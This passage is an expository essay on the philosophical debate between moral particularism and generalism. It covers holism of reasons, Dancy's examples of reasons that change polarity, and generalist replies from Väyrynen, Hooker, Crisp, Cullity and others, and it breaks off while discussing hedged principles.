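# Moral particularism and the uncodifiability of practical wisdom

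## What do particularists and generalists disagree about?

Moral particularism is a family of views that deny moral principles a basic role in morality or in moral judgment. Moral generalism is the opposing family of views, which give principles such a role. Particularists and generalists disagree more about the structure of morality than about which acts are right. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill disagreed deeply about what makes an act right, yet both were generalists because each believed that a general principle could capture the answer. Most major figures in the history of moral philosophy believed this too, as Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*.

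Suppose a guest at a party thinks of a funny remark. Its being funny is a reason to make it. Later the guest sits down next to someone whose father has just died, and thinks of the same remark. Now its being funny seems to be no reason to make it, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives a barer version of this example. Particularists and generalists will mostly agree about what the guest should do in each conversation, but they disagree about why. A generalist expects some principle, perhaps about kindness or about causing pain, to cover both conversations and explain why they differ. A particularist thinks the facts of each conversation can fully explain what the guest should do, and that a guest with good judgment can see it without applying a principle.

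Common opinion leans towards generalism, since people tend to think of a moral person as a person of principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, written from the particularist's side, traces the appeal of this picture to two thoughts. The first is that an act can hardly just be wrong, so its wrongness must come from its relation to some principle. The second is that a good judge must get from the ordinary facts of a case to a verdict, which would be magic unless the judge had at least an implicit grasp of regularities connecting the two. Particularists reject both thoughts. They see principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that may even lead that person into error.

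Particularists and serious generalists agree on some of the claims made for particularism. Chappell (2005), reviewing *Ethics without Principles* by the leading particularist Jonathan Dancy, lists several such truisms: that the details of a case matter, that nobody should reach moral decisions mechanically, and that even applying a rule takes judgment. The disagreement between the two sides must lie elsewhere, and finding it requires a sharper idea of what a principle is.

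### What counts as a moral principle

A moral principle is a general statement that links a kind of act, or a feature of acts, to a moral verdict or a moral reason. An absolute principle links a kind of act to a final verdict, such as that every lie is wrong, whatever else can be said for it. A contributory principle links a feature to a reason, such as that an act's being a lie always counts against it, though features in its favour may outweigh this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates the difference with a lie that saves a life. The lie is wrong under the absolute principle, whereas under the contributory one the lying makes the act worse, the rescue makes it better, and the act may well be right on balance. A contributory reason (many philosophers write "pro tanto reason") is a consideration that counts for or against an act without settling the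 verdict alone. Its polarity is whether it counts for or against the act.

Kant and Mill believed in principles that determine whether an act is right or wrong overall. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross believed only in contributory principles, which identify features that count for or against an act, and thought that these features combine in ways too complex for any formula. Väyrynen treats this as a disagreement among generalists. Particularists disagree with both sides because they think that even which features matter in a given case, and whether they count for or against an act, depends too much on context for a principle to determine.

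Particularists and generalists disagree about moral principles in a demanding sense. According to Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles*, a genuine principle must hold for merely possible cases as well as actual ones, and it must not mention particular people, places or dates. It must also be informative and help to explain why the acts it covers are right or wrong. Not every true general statement about morality is a principle in this sense. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is true, and no particularist needs to deny it. Particularists also don't object to rules of thumb that summarise how past cases turned out.

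That last requirement concerns one of the two jobs that philosophers have given to principles. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, and a guide helps people decide what to do. The longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares investing in shares, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but doesn't help anyone choose what to buy today, while "have a diversified portfolio" is useful advice. Utilitarians usually treat the principle of maximising happiness only as a standard, and leave daily decisions to the maxims of common sense. Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the demand to act only on maxims one could will as universal law, to be both. A guide need not work mechanically. Väyrynen borrows an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that teachers should set work adjusted to each student's ability, which is a good guide even though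 following it takes a good deal of judgment.

One argument seems to settle the debate immediately in the generalists' favour. Almost everyone on both sides accepts supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. If it was fine to make the remark at the start of the party and wrong to make it an hour later, something non-moral must also have changed, such as who was listening. Suppose we had a complete description of the first conversation, including every non-moral fact about the world in which it took place. Supervenience implies that any act that fits this description is also fine. This is a universal and necessary truth that connects non-moral facts to a moral verdict.

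Both sides agree that a statement linking the complete description of an act to a moral verdict is not a principle. The complete description includes many facts that are irrelevant to the verdict (Väyrynen's example is that the act took place east of Hollywood), and irrelevant facts ruin an explanation. The description may also be too long for any human being to think. Joining the descriptions of all possible cases with "or" produces a list that doesn't explain what the cases have in common. Richard Holton, in the second half of the joint symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), puts the point in terms of size. There are infinitely many possible acts, so the list would be infinite, and a single principle containing it would be infinitely long. Particularists can safely deny that a finite set of finite principles would cover every case. Some generalists, among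 them Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, start from supervenience, but they need further premises about how people master moral words.

### Five ways to be a particularist

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, distinguish five forms of opposition to principles in their book *Principled Ethics*. What follows paraphrases their wording, as given in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

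1. Principle eliminativism: there are no true moral principles.
2. Principle scepticism: there is no good reason to think that there are any.
3. Principled particularism: no finite set of moral principles is enough to capture all moral truths.
4. Anti-transcendental particularism: moral thought and judgment can exist without a suitable supply of moral principles.
5. Principle abstinence: people ought not to rely on moral principles.

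The generalist counterpart of each particularist claim is its denial, and McKeever and Ridge accept all five denials. Particularists also have to say which principles they oppose. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, for instance, oppose principles that start from non-moral features but accept ones that link one moral idea to another, such as that an act's being just always counts in its favour, whereas Dancy opposes both kinds.

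Eliminativism is the boldest of the five positions and the easiest to refute, since a single true and informative principle would disprove it. Scepticism is only a little harder to refute, since it would take a good argument for one principle. Abstinence is advice, and someone could follow it while believing that true standards exist but make poor guides. Dancy still thinks the theoretical question affects practice. In *Ethics without Principles*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he remarks that people who came to accept that there are no principles would probably think differently.

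Principled particularism is Holton's proposal, and it turns on the order of two phrases. Compare these claims:

- (A) There is a finite set of true principles which, together with the non-moral facts, entails every true moral verdict.
- (B) For every true moral verdict, there is a finite set of true principles which, together with the non-moral facts, entails it.

Holton denies A and accepts B. Some set of principles shows why the guest should keep quiet beside the mourner, and some set, possibly a different one, shows why the joke was fine earlier, but no single set covers every possible verdict. Holton models this on arithmetic, where the logician Kurt Gödel's work shows that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths and nothing false. Any given truth still follows from some set of axioms, if only because one can add it as an axiom. Holton's version concedes a lot to the generalist,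 since people can still use principles to justify a verdict to themselves and to others. But they cannot use principles as a procedure for finding the verdict, because they never know in advance which set to start from.

Dancy came to favour the anti-transcendental version. In *Ethics without Principles* (2004) he denied that moral thought and judgment depend on "the provision of a suitable supply of moral principles". This is the hardest form to refute, because it asserts so little. Even if a generalist proved a dozen principles true, Dancy could accept them all and reply that morality happens to show those patterns but does not depend on them. Väyrynen makes the same observation about a closely related claim, that morality in no way depends on there being true principles, and ranks that claim as logically weaker than eliminativism or scepticism. No example can prove dependence, so an opponent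 needs an argument about what morality is or what moral judgment requires.

Dancy's formula is hard to attack, but Chappell objects that, taken literally, it is obviously true. People can think morally without principles, she argues, just as they can type a novel with their elbows, but the important question is whether they can do it well. Väyrynen makes much the same correction. Many generalists grant that some people make moral judgments without relying on any principle, even implicitly, and doubt only that such people reliably judge correctly. Read as a claim about reliability, the thesis is worth arguing about, but it is also easier to attack, since anything that bears on reliability bears on it.

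### Where the dispute came from

Particularists trace their view to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows, held that generalisations about conduct are true only "for the most part", and wrote that "judgment depends on perception". Scholars disagree on whether this makes him a particularist. Generalists have no comparable historical figure to cite, probably because the great generalists defended generalism only indirectly, by defending their own principles.

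The first particularist in the modern sense may have been A. C. Ewing, who argued in 1929 that there were only two plausible ways to make morality a matter of principle, consequentialism and an ethics of duty, and that neither was defensible. A year later Ross took a more moderate position. He listed prima facie duties, such as gratitude, which always bear on what one should do, but he declined to look for exceptionless principles about what one should do all things considered. The label was unfortunate, as Ross later recognised, because "prima facie" suggests a duty that may disappear on inspection, and he meant a real contributory reason that other reasons can outweigh. Later particularists also refused to codify final verdicts, but they rejected Ross's claim that gratitude or a promise always counts the same way.

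Dancy's more immediate opponent was R. M. Hare, who built his ethics on universalizability, the principle that anyone who judges one act wrong must also judge any relevantly similar act wrong. Dancy found a further assumption in this principle, that a feature that counts for or against an act in one case must count the same way wherever it occurs. He rejected that assumption, and in *Moral Reasons* (1993) he described his conclusions as the "mirror image" of Hare's. Other philosophers think he misread Hare. Dancy told Chappell that Hare coined the word "particularism".

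John McDowell came to the subject through Aristotle. In a 1979 passage quoted by Donnan (2008) in *Moral Particularism*, he wrote that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person". He does not usually call himself a particularist. McNaughton, who taught an undergraduate course with Dancy at Keele, drew on both Dancy and McDowell in *Moral Vision* (1988), where he argued that particularism makes better sense of moral conflict and gives grounds to distrust the idea of a moral expert. Generalists, who had mostly argued for specific principles, now had to defend principles in general. Their criticism moved the debate from the claim that there are no principles towards the claim that morality does not depend on them.

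### Two claims that come apart

This history involves two claims that are easily confused, though neither follows from the other. Holism of reasons is the view that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another, as with the funny remark. Uncodifiability is the claim that what a practically wise person knows cannot be fully stated in rules that yield the right verdicts when applied mechanically. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the settled ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it.

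Particularists usually claim both that no finite, exceptionless principles specify in descriptive terms when a moral verdict is justified, and that at least some considerations change their polarity. In his half of the symposium with Holton, Garrett Cullity calls these claims "logically independent" and names philosophers who hold one without the other. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that considerations change polarity, but they reject the claim about principles. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz do the reverse.

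Holton's compost heap shows how the first combination is possible. The worms in a heap need a certain level of acidity, so adding alkaline material helps a heap that is too acid and harms one that is already alkaline. A gardener could still write down complete rules for the heap, provided that they mention its present state as well as what goes on it. If jokes were like compost, whether funniness counted for or against telling a joke would depend on the listener, but a short handbook would still cover every party.

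Crisp's position shows how the second is possible. He holds that in cases like the remark, a virtue or a vice supplies the ultimate reason. Making the joke is sociable at the party and cruel beside the mourner, and cruelty always counts against an act. In *Ethics without reasons?*, a later discussion of Dancy's book, Crisp adds that it is hard to see how causing suffering to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an act. But constant reasons do not amount to a set of rules for reaching verdicts, because weighing one reason against another may itself be impossible to codify, as Ross thought it was.

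Particularists and generalists can both accept uncodifiability. McKeever and Ridge reject all five forms of particularism, but they readily agree that no set of moral principles is an algorithm that anyone could apply mechanically to get correct judgments. They expect that judgment will always be needed. To challenge generalists like these, a defender of uncodifiability has to make the stronger argument that principles would fall short of what the wise person knows even if someone applied them with judgment.

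## Can the same fact count for an act in one case and against it in another?

Particularists usually begin their case with holism of reasons, the idea behind the example of the funny remark. The rival view, atomism, holds that a reason in one case is a reason in every case, and always on the same side. Fehige (2005), in *In the balance*, a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, illustrates additivity with a lump of butter, which adds the same weight to any pile it is put on. Atomists about reasons need not claim this much. Kirchin (2003) points out in *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument* that generalists can let the strength of a reason vary as long as its direction stays fixed, so that telling the truth may count heavily for one act and only slightly for another.

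### What holism claims

*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, contains a precise version of holism. Slightly reworded, it runs:

Any non-normative feature that counts as a reason for or against an act in one possible case counts the opposite way, or not at all, in some other possible case.

A non-normative feature is one that a person can describe without evaluating anything, such as that an act would cause pain or that someone promised to do it. Holism requires only that the force of such features could vary, so some reasons may never in fact vary. Even if every promise ever made gave the person who made it a reason to keep it, holism could still be true, as long as there could be a promise that gave no reason. To refute the holist, an opponent has to find a feature that could not lose its force in any case, however strange.

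One such feature would refute holism as defined above, since the definition covers every reason. Atomism also covers every reason, so a single reason that varies would refute it. The two views could both be false, if some reasons vary and others cannot. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp distinguishes strong holism, which excludes invariant reasons, from weak holism, which allows them. The definition above is of strong holism. Dancy has sometimes made a weaker claim, which a weak holist can accept. In his 2004 book he wrote that if any reasons are invariant, this is because of their specific content and not because they are reasons.

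### Dancy's cases

Dancy's best-known case concerns belief. If a ball looks red to Anna, that is normally a reason for her to believe that it is red. But if she believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the ball's looking red is a reason for her to believe that it is blue. Dancy insists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that its looking red is then no evidence at all that it is red, rather than evidence outweighed by stronger evidence that it is blue.

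Most of his other cases concern action. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. If I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but Little Joe's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them. We usually have reason not to cause pain, but if every right action pained Satan, his pain would be no reason to stop acting rightly. A fact can even count both ways at once. If a journal has already published two of an author's articles on a topic, that may be both a reason for the editor to accept a third and a reason to refuse it.

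The oddest case is a promise not to keep one's next three promises. Ben makes this promise to his brother, then promises a neighbour that he will water her plants. His promise to water them now seems to be a reason not to, because watering them would break his word to his brother. An atomist could answer that both promises count in the usual way and that Ben has to break one of them. Alternatively, Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, holds that a promise to break a promise to someone else is immoral, and that immoral promises have no force. On this view, Ben has his usual reason to water the plants, but his promise to his brother gives him no reason to do anything. Anyone who accepts this view therefore grants that the bare fact of having promised gives a reason in some cases and not in others.

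Some atomists deny Dancy's verdicts. Hedonistic utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, will count Little Joe's pleasure in favour of squashing the worms. They can explain our reluctance to agree by saying that we are really condemning Joe and not his act. Noah Lemos, whom Hooker discusses, also thinks that sadistic pleasure is a good. He argues that when a wicked man enjoys his victim's suffering, part of what is so bad is that the man gets a benefit he does not deserve, and the pleasure could not be a benefit unless it were good. Hooker finds the argument intriguing but not compelling, because a pleasure might benefit the man and still have no moral value, or even make things morally worse. Denial also helps with only a few of the examples, since few people will insist that I have some reason to return the library's book to the thief.

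Since about 2000 Dancy has relied less on such cases and more on an analogy. He takes it as agreed that reasons for belief vary with context, as do ordinary practical reasons and aesthetic ones (a metaphor can be telling in one context and trite in another). He finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic, especially as nobody can say confidently which reasons are moral. The analogy is weaker than he suggests. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* questions whether the colour drug is a typical case, since it is much harder to imagine what could reverse a person's reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3, or that she exists. Hooker doubts that action is enough like belief. If a pressing responsibility makes me break a promise to you, I still owe you an apology, whereas evidence I have found to be misleading may no longer count for anything. He concludes that we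 should not expect an argument from belief to persuade anyone who starts out sceptical of particularism.

### Disablers and opposing reasons

A robber holds a knife to Clara and makes her promise to bring him money the next day. Her promise gives her no reason to bring it. The duress is what Dancy calls a disabler, a condition that stops a consideration from being a reason. When Clara makes an ordinary promise to a friend, her reason to keep it is that she promised. The fact that nobody forced her is an enabler, a condition without which her promise would not be a reason, but it does not itself count in favour of keeping the promise. An intensifier strengthens a reason, as when the friend has turned down other offers of help because she is relying on Clara. An attenuator weakens one, as perhaps when the friend has found someone else in the meantime. The course handout adds "flippers", which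 turn what would have been a reason for something into a reason against it, as the colour drug does with the look of the ball.

A reason that is outweighed still counts, unlike one that is disabled. Suppose Clara has freely promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way she finds an injured stranger who needs a lift to hospital. The stranger's need outweighs her promise, so she should drive the stranger. But the promise still counts, so she owes her friend an apology, and she ought to do both if she can. Now suppose a robber has forced Clara to promise to bring him money. The duress disables this promise, so she owes him no apology for staying at home, and she would have no reason to bring him the money even if she lost nothing by it.

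Holists depend on this distinction between a reason and its conditions. If being unforced were part of Clara's reason for meeting her friend, she would lack that reason in the robber's case, and no reason would have changed polarity. Atomists have taken the view that such conditions are part of the reason.

### Is the reason larger than it looks?

The atomist's most general reply is that Dancy's cases look like reversals only because he describes the reasons too briefly. A "whole" reason includes the background conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jonathan Bennett, Crisp, Hooker and Raz among the philosophers who have proposed such reasons. In the drug case, Hooker suggests, Anna's normal reason for believing that the ball is red is that it looks red and that she believes conditions are standard, though people leave out the second part because they take it for granted.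 After she takes the drug, she has a different reason, which includes her belief about the drug. Hooker treats promises the same way. He holds that it always counts in favour of an act that it would keep a morally permissible promise that nobody got from you by coercion or deception. He adds that a weak bargaining position is not coercion, since people in weak positions often badly need others to trust their promises.

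Raz argues for whole reasons from what he calls the intelligibility of value, the idea that there is always an explanation of why good things are good and bad things bad. If a promise counts in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. Holists place that difference outside the reason. Raz thinks this cannot be right, because a reason is whatever counts for or against an act, and on the holist's view some of what matters to evaluating the act would not be part of the reasons for or against it.

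Dancy accepts that there is always an explanation for why a fact counts differently in different cases, but he denies that the explanation is part of the reason. Suppose a critic keeps adding conditions until nobody can think of a counterexample: Clara promised, what she promised was not immoral, nobody forced her, and so on. Only the fact that she promised counts in favour of keeping the promise. That nobody forced her does not itself count in favour of meeting her friend. In Dancy's view, the finished list guarantees that it contains a reason, but it is not itself a reason. He sees no ground for assuming that a reason needs such a guarantee.

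This reply does not settle the matter. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* notes that Dancy writes as if his opponents had combined a reason with a separate enabler, when they deny that the two were ever separate. Dancy has also argued that the list of conditions would keep growing until it included every non-normative property of the act, or at least too many for anyone to use in deliberating. But for any of his own cases, it is hard to think of more than three or four plausible conditions. He can still reply that nothing requires the list to stop, though this supports weak holism at most.

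Cullity, in the symposium by Cullity and Holton, gives a better argument for keeping reasons small. A reason for me to do something must be able to motivate me to do it, insofar as I am rational and know the facts. To act on a motive is to explain to myself, perhaps unconsciously, why I am doing what I do. And it is rational to mention something in an explanation only if it departs from what we normally expect. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard normally flower before the harvest and so keep the birds off the grapes. If they fail to flower one year, that explains the bird damage. But if they never flower before the harvest, their failure to flower doesn't explain the damage, even though flowering would have prevented it. In the same way, my reason for going to the pub is that I would enjoy it. I would have no such reason if my enjoyment were sadistic, but it does not follow that "non-sadistically"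 is part of my reason.

Cullity also uses this to answer Raz. My reason for an innocent evening out doesn't include the fact that the enjoyment is not malicious, but an act's being malicious is a reason against doing it. So the fact that explains the difference between the two cases is among the reasons for and against acts, though it is not part of the reason whose polarity it changes.

Crisp draws the opposite lesson from explanation. He argues in *Ethics without reasons?* that the main difficulty with weak holism is that justifying an act can be seen as analogous to explaining it, which leads to an atomist conception of reasons. The two philosophers seem to have different explanations in mind. Cullity is thinking of the explanation a sensible person would give, which leaves out the normal background, whereas a complete explanation would include everything that had to be in place. If a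 reason is what a rational person acts on, Cullity has the better case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that a whole reason is such a large complex of facts that it may seldom recur from one case to another, and that it is doubtful that people act on anything so large. If a reason is whatever fully explains why an act has something to be said for it, the atomist's version is at least as natural, though both sides can agree about when Clara should keep her word.

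### Do only borrowed reasons vary?

A more modest atomist can accept that some reasons vary from case to case but insist that others cannot. Ross distinguished derived duties from underived ones. Dancy's example is a duty to go up to London to see his son Hugh, which derives from the general duty to keep promises. The fact that Hugh is expecting him is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, depending on whether it is connected with something like a promise. McNaughton and Rawling have defended a version of this view, in which a core of constant reasons supports others that vary. On the handout's rough definition, a feature gives a derived reason when it makes the act have some further feature that gives a basic reason.

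Hooker's replies work well for some of Dancy's examples. Dancy says that expecting a place to be almost empty can be a reason to go there or a reason to stay away. Hooker replies that the real reasons are benefit and harm. A secluded spot is a pleasant place to think in bright sunshine but may be traumatising in the middle of the night, and solitude matters only because of its effects on you. Dancy also notes that a candidate's wanting a job very badly can be a reason to appoint her or a reason not to. Hooker suggests that her eagerness is evidence, either that she would work hard or that nobody else will hire her. The same fact can support different conclusions in different cases, while the things it is evidence for keep the same importance.

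The promise to the robber is harder to treat this way. An atomist could say that promises matter only because breaking them wrongs someone, and that Clara does not wrong the robber. But breaking a promise wrongs someone only if other conditions hold, such as that nobody forced the promise. The distinction between basic and derived reasons then depends on the idea of a whole reason, which it was supposed to replace. Ross has a further problem because he listed keeping promises among the underived duties, and duress and immoral promises are counterexamples to that one, so anyone who wants a constant core needs better candidates for it.

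### Kindness, cruelty and the torturer's brow

Crisp looks to the virtues for reasons that always count the same way. Words such as "kind", "cruel" and "just" express thick concepts, which both describe an act and evaluate it, whereas thin concepts such as "right" and "good" only or mainly evaluate. In Crisp's view, justice normally requires me to return a borrowed book, but hardly requires it if the lender stole the book. The significance of having borrowed it therefore varies from case to case, while justice always counts in an act's favour. He calls such reasons ultimate because once I have shown that my act is just, nobody can sensibly ask what ground I have for doing it.

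Dancy answers with the example of a torturer who is sweating at his work. Wiping his brow would be considerate, but Dancy thinks this is no reason to do it, because the torture cancels the reason his discomfort would ordinarily give us. Dancy also thinks a cruel response may sometimes be exactly what a situation calls for.

A defender of the virtues can question whether wiping a torturer's brow is considerate. Kirchin thinks that simply denying this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether an act can be kind when it helps someone do evil. A better reply is that kindness, properly understood, directs our concern to the victim and away from the torturer. Kirchin is not satisfied with this either, because Dancy needs only the claim that wiping the brow would be kind to some extent, and that seems true. To deny it, the generalist needs an account of kindness that does more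 than save the theory.

The example of cruelty is less persuasive. Kirchin imagines someone who causes another person distress to teach a lesson, where the distress is the whole point and does not count against the lesson. But if the distress is deserved and proportionate, many people would call the lesson harsh rather than cruel. If it really is cruel, they would expect the teacher to regret it, which suggests that the cruelty counted against it even if the lesson was worth it. Rebecca Stangl defends a view on which Dancy is right about the torturer's brow but wrong about cruelty. She holds that an act's being virtuous in some respect can fail to count in its favour, and can even count against it, but that an act's being vicious in some respect always counts against it.

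Constantine Sandis combines the two positions in another way, by separating character from action. He accepts general directives about what sort of person to be, such as "be kind", but denies that an act's kindness must always count in favour of doing it. This helps to explain why most people still admire kind people after considering the example of the torturer's brow, since someone can have every reason to become considerate without having any reason to wipe that brow.

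McNaughton and Rawling also argue that counting morally is central to thick concepts, and that a particularist who puts justice on the same footing as any other feature cannot explain why. Crisp adds that an extreme particularist cannot explain why seriously harming people matters so often, while the fact that the harm occurs on a Tuesday never matters. Kirchin replies on behalf of a moderate particularism on which some features have a default polarity that they keep unless something else in the case changes it. On this view, cruelty counts against an act by default, while the fact that it is Tuesday has no default polarity.

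An atomist can respond to the appeal to defaults, however, by saying that if cruelty counts against an act except in condition q, then "cruelty without q" always counts against it. Kirchin answers that the list of exceptions may have no end, and a description that ends in "and so on" does not pick out a feature. He argues that there may be infinitely many ways for an act to be cruel, and so infinitely many ways for its cruelty to interact with the rest of the situation. He does not claim that this is conclusive, and it isn't, because having many ways to be cruel doesn't imply having many exceptions. There are countless ways to break a leg, for example, but it doesn't follow that there are countless circumstances in which a broken leg is not regrettable.

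### Imagining a reason on its own

Ross held that we can learn from a single case that a feature counts the same way everywhere. On his account, we first see that the feature matters in the case before us and then immediately grasp that it must always matter, a process he called intuitive induction. One theory of relevance would explain how this works. On this theory, a feature is relevant in a case just when it would decide the issue in any case where it was the only relevant feature. If so, anyone who sees that a promise matters in one case has already seen something about promises in every case.

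Dancy attacks this isolation test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His main objection is that the test is empty, since any feature, even the fact that it is Tuesday, would decide the issue if it were the only relevant one. Deleting the word "relevant" doesn't help, because one would then have to imagine an act that was kind and had no other features, which makes no sense. The test also misses reasons that exist only if other reasons do. Dancy's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other; in his view, one prisoner has reasons only if the other does. Even where the test could be run, he thinks it is a strange way to measure a contribution, like judging how much a footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone if he had been alone on the pitch.

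These are good objections to a method, but they don't show that any reason varies. They only leave the atomist without one popular argument for constant reasons. They also cause some trouble for Dancy. The course handout points out that he often explains enablers by what would have happened without them, although he thinks it a mistake to explain reasons that way. If imagining a case with something removed is a poor guide to what a reason contributes, it may be a poor guide to what an enabler contributes too.

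### Reasons that may never vary

Crisp's hardest case for the strong holist is causing suffering to a non-rational being. This rules out the most familiar ways in which suffering might stop counting against an act, since a dog cannot deserve its pain as punishment, agree to it for the sake of a goal or enjoy the thought of having endured it. Suppose a vet must give a dog an injection and has two that work equally well, one of them painful. She has to use the painless one. If only the painful one is available, she should use it, but the pain still counts against doing so, even though the benefit of the treatment outweighs it. A strong holist has to describe a possible case in which the dog's pain would count for nothing, or in the act's favour, and it is not obvious what such a case would be like.

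Dancy could repeat his remark that an invariant reason is invariant because of its content. That may well be true of suffering, but he would then be accepting weak holism.

Cullity defends a version of weak holism that he calls weak particularism about reasons. He thinks that how enjoyment counts varies from case to case, but that inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. He also argues that it is always wrong. If you must hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, you may do it for that reason, but not for fun. To find more examples, he suggests taking a kind of enjoyment that gives no reason to act and describing it in a way that includes the agent's motive, such as stealing for enjoyment or annoying someone for enjoyment. This differs from the atomist's method of building conditions into a reason. That nobody forced Clara to promise does not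 count in favour of keeping her word, whereas the fact that a person hurts others for fun is part of what is wrong with hurting them.

To explain why some reasons vary and others don't, Cullity introduces presumptive reasons, which are contributory reasons unless something undermines them. Examples are that I would enjoy something, that I promised to do it, that someone wants to know the truth, and that someone needs my help. Each refers to something whose content may be good or bad. People can enjoy or promise to do both harmless and vicious things. When the content is bad, the consideration gives no reason. For example, there is no reason to be truthful to a murderer looking for his victim, since respect for other people's purposes does not extend to his. Cullity uses other presumptive reasons to explain why the content is bad. Malicious enjoyment is bad because it is directed against people's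 needs, and enjoying domination is bad because it is directed against their will. This gives Raz much of the explanation he asked for without making the undermining conditions part of the reasons themselves.

The account fits Dancy's examples better than either extreme does. Promises, pleasure and illegality lose their force or change direction in easily understood cases, and the atomist can keep them constant only by adding to each reason some conditions that nobody would offer in favour of the act. But an animal's suffering seems to count against causing it in every case anyone has described. Holism survives in its weak form, since Dancy can still maintain that a fact does not have to be the same reason everywhere just because it is a reason somewhere. However, Cullity's presumptive reasons and the things that undermine them look orderly enough to write down, so it is a further question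 whether reasons that vary leave any less room for principles.

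## Do changing reasons rule out moral principles?

Particularists often move straight from holism to the rejection of principles. If a fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, they argue, no general statement can capture how it counts. Väyrynen describes this "argument from holism" as the most prominent argument for particularism. McKeever and Ridge, Väyrynen and other generalists reply that the conclusion would not follow even if holism were true. One rule is enough to show why:

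The fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it, unless the listener is grieving, when it is a reason not to.

The rule is finite, and the polarity of funniness changes within it. If the rule is true, then both holism about funniness and a principle about funniness are true. A particularist may well object that the rule is false because it leaves out other exceptions, but that objection needs more support than the fact that reasons change. Holton drew the same lesson from his compost heap example, and concluded that the argument for particularism needs a second premise, that there are infinitely many morally relevant considerations. *Turning on Default Reasons* similarly describes particularists' strong claims about what can be a moral reason as unsurprising, since codifying morality would look much more plausible if the possible reasons were few enough to manage.

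A generalist can even accept Dancy's view of what a reason includes. Väyrynen compares two principles about promises. Under the first, the fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless you promised under deception or duress. Under the second, the reason is that you made an informed and uncoerced promise. The two principles agree about every case, but they may explain the cases differently. The first is still a principle even though it keeps duress outside the reason, as Dancy wants.

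McKeever and Ridge find this structure in Kant. On their reading, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the pursuit of it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise has no weight. If a swindler would be delighted to receive your savings, his delight gives you no reason to hand them over. Kant would then be a holist about happiness but clearly not a particularist.

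Some philosophers go further and use principles to explain why reasons vary. In *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, Piller (2006) argues that holism is true, but "uninterestingly" so. In his view, a fact can be "normatively connected" to an act without being a reason for it, and principles about this weaker connection best explain why the same fact is a reason in only some cases. *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) criticizes particularists for stressing holism without having been able to explain it, and offers an explanation based on a few simple assumptions.

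### Would the principles be accidents?

Dancy replies that holism is consistent with principles, but that if holism is true, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". Suppose every house on a street happens to have a blue door. That generalisation would be true, but no door would be blue because of it, and it would give a new owner no reason to expect the next coat of paint to be blue. If moral principles were like this, there would be little point in centring moral philosophy on the search for them.

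As Väyrynen presents it, this argument claims that particularism explains holism better than generalism does, not that holism excludes principles. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether a principle is an accident depends on what goodness and rightness are, not on whether reasons vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that goodness simply is non-malicious pleasure. For this person, pleasure is good in some cases and not in others, as holists believe, but the principle connecting pleasure with goodness is no more an accident than the fact that water contains hydrogen.

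Few people accept that theory of goodness, but the example still counts against Dancy's argument, which needed holism alone to make principles accidental. The rule about jokes suggests a more ordinary answer. A funny remark is usually worth making because the listener will enjoy it. Someone whose father has just died probably won't enjoy it, and may feel that the speaker is making light of the death. These effects explain both halves of the rule, and they will be much the same at other funerals. Dancy already accepts that there must be some explanation whenever a fact changes its polarity, and if that explanation also applies to other cases, the resulting pattern is not a coincidence.

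A particularist could still ask whether the principle helps make an act wrong. Some recent philosophers treat this as a question about grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts that make it the case. Gideon Rosen and David Enoch hold that a moral principle is part of what makes a particular act wrong, much as a statute is part of what makes it illegal to park somewhere. Selim Berker holds that the ordinary features of the act make it wrong by themselves, and that the principle helps to explain its wrongness only by referring to those features. On Rosen and Enoch's view, morality depends on principles in the sense Dancy denies. Berker's view is closer to the particularist's claim about the guest at the party, that the facts of the conversation are enough. It is still compatible with generalism, because a principle could hold in every possible case and figure in good explanations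 without helping to make an act wrong.

### Principles that survive exceptions

The rule about jokes seems to have further exceptions. Suppose the mourner is telling funny stories about his father and wants to hear more of them. Then the fact that a remark is funny seems once more to be a reason to make it, even though the listener is grieving. We can add a clause for this case, but someone will then think of another exception. For any act and any principle that favours it, we can think of some further feature that would make the act bad. Holton calls this the supersession argument.

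Generalists can respond in two ways. They can keep adding clauses to a principle and maintain that the list is finite, perhaps because people with limited minds could not otherwise know right from wrong. Or they can accept a hedged principle, which allows for exceptions without listing them. A careless hedge, such as "lying is wrong, except when it isn't", explains nothing.

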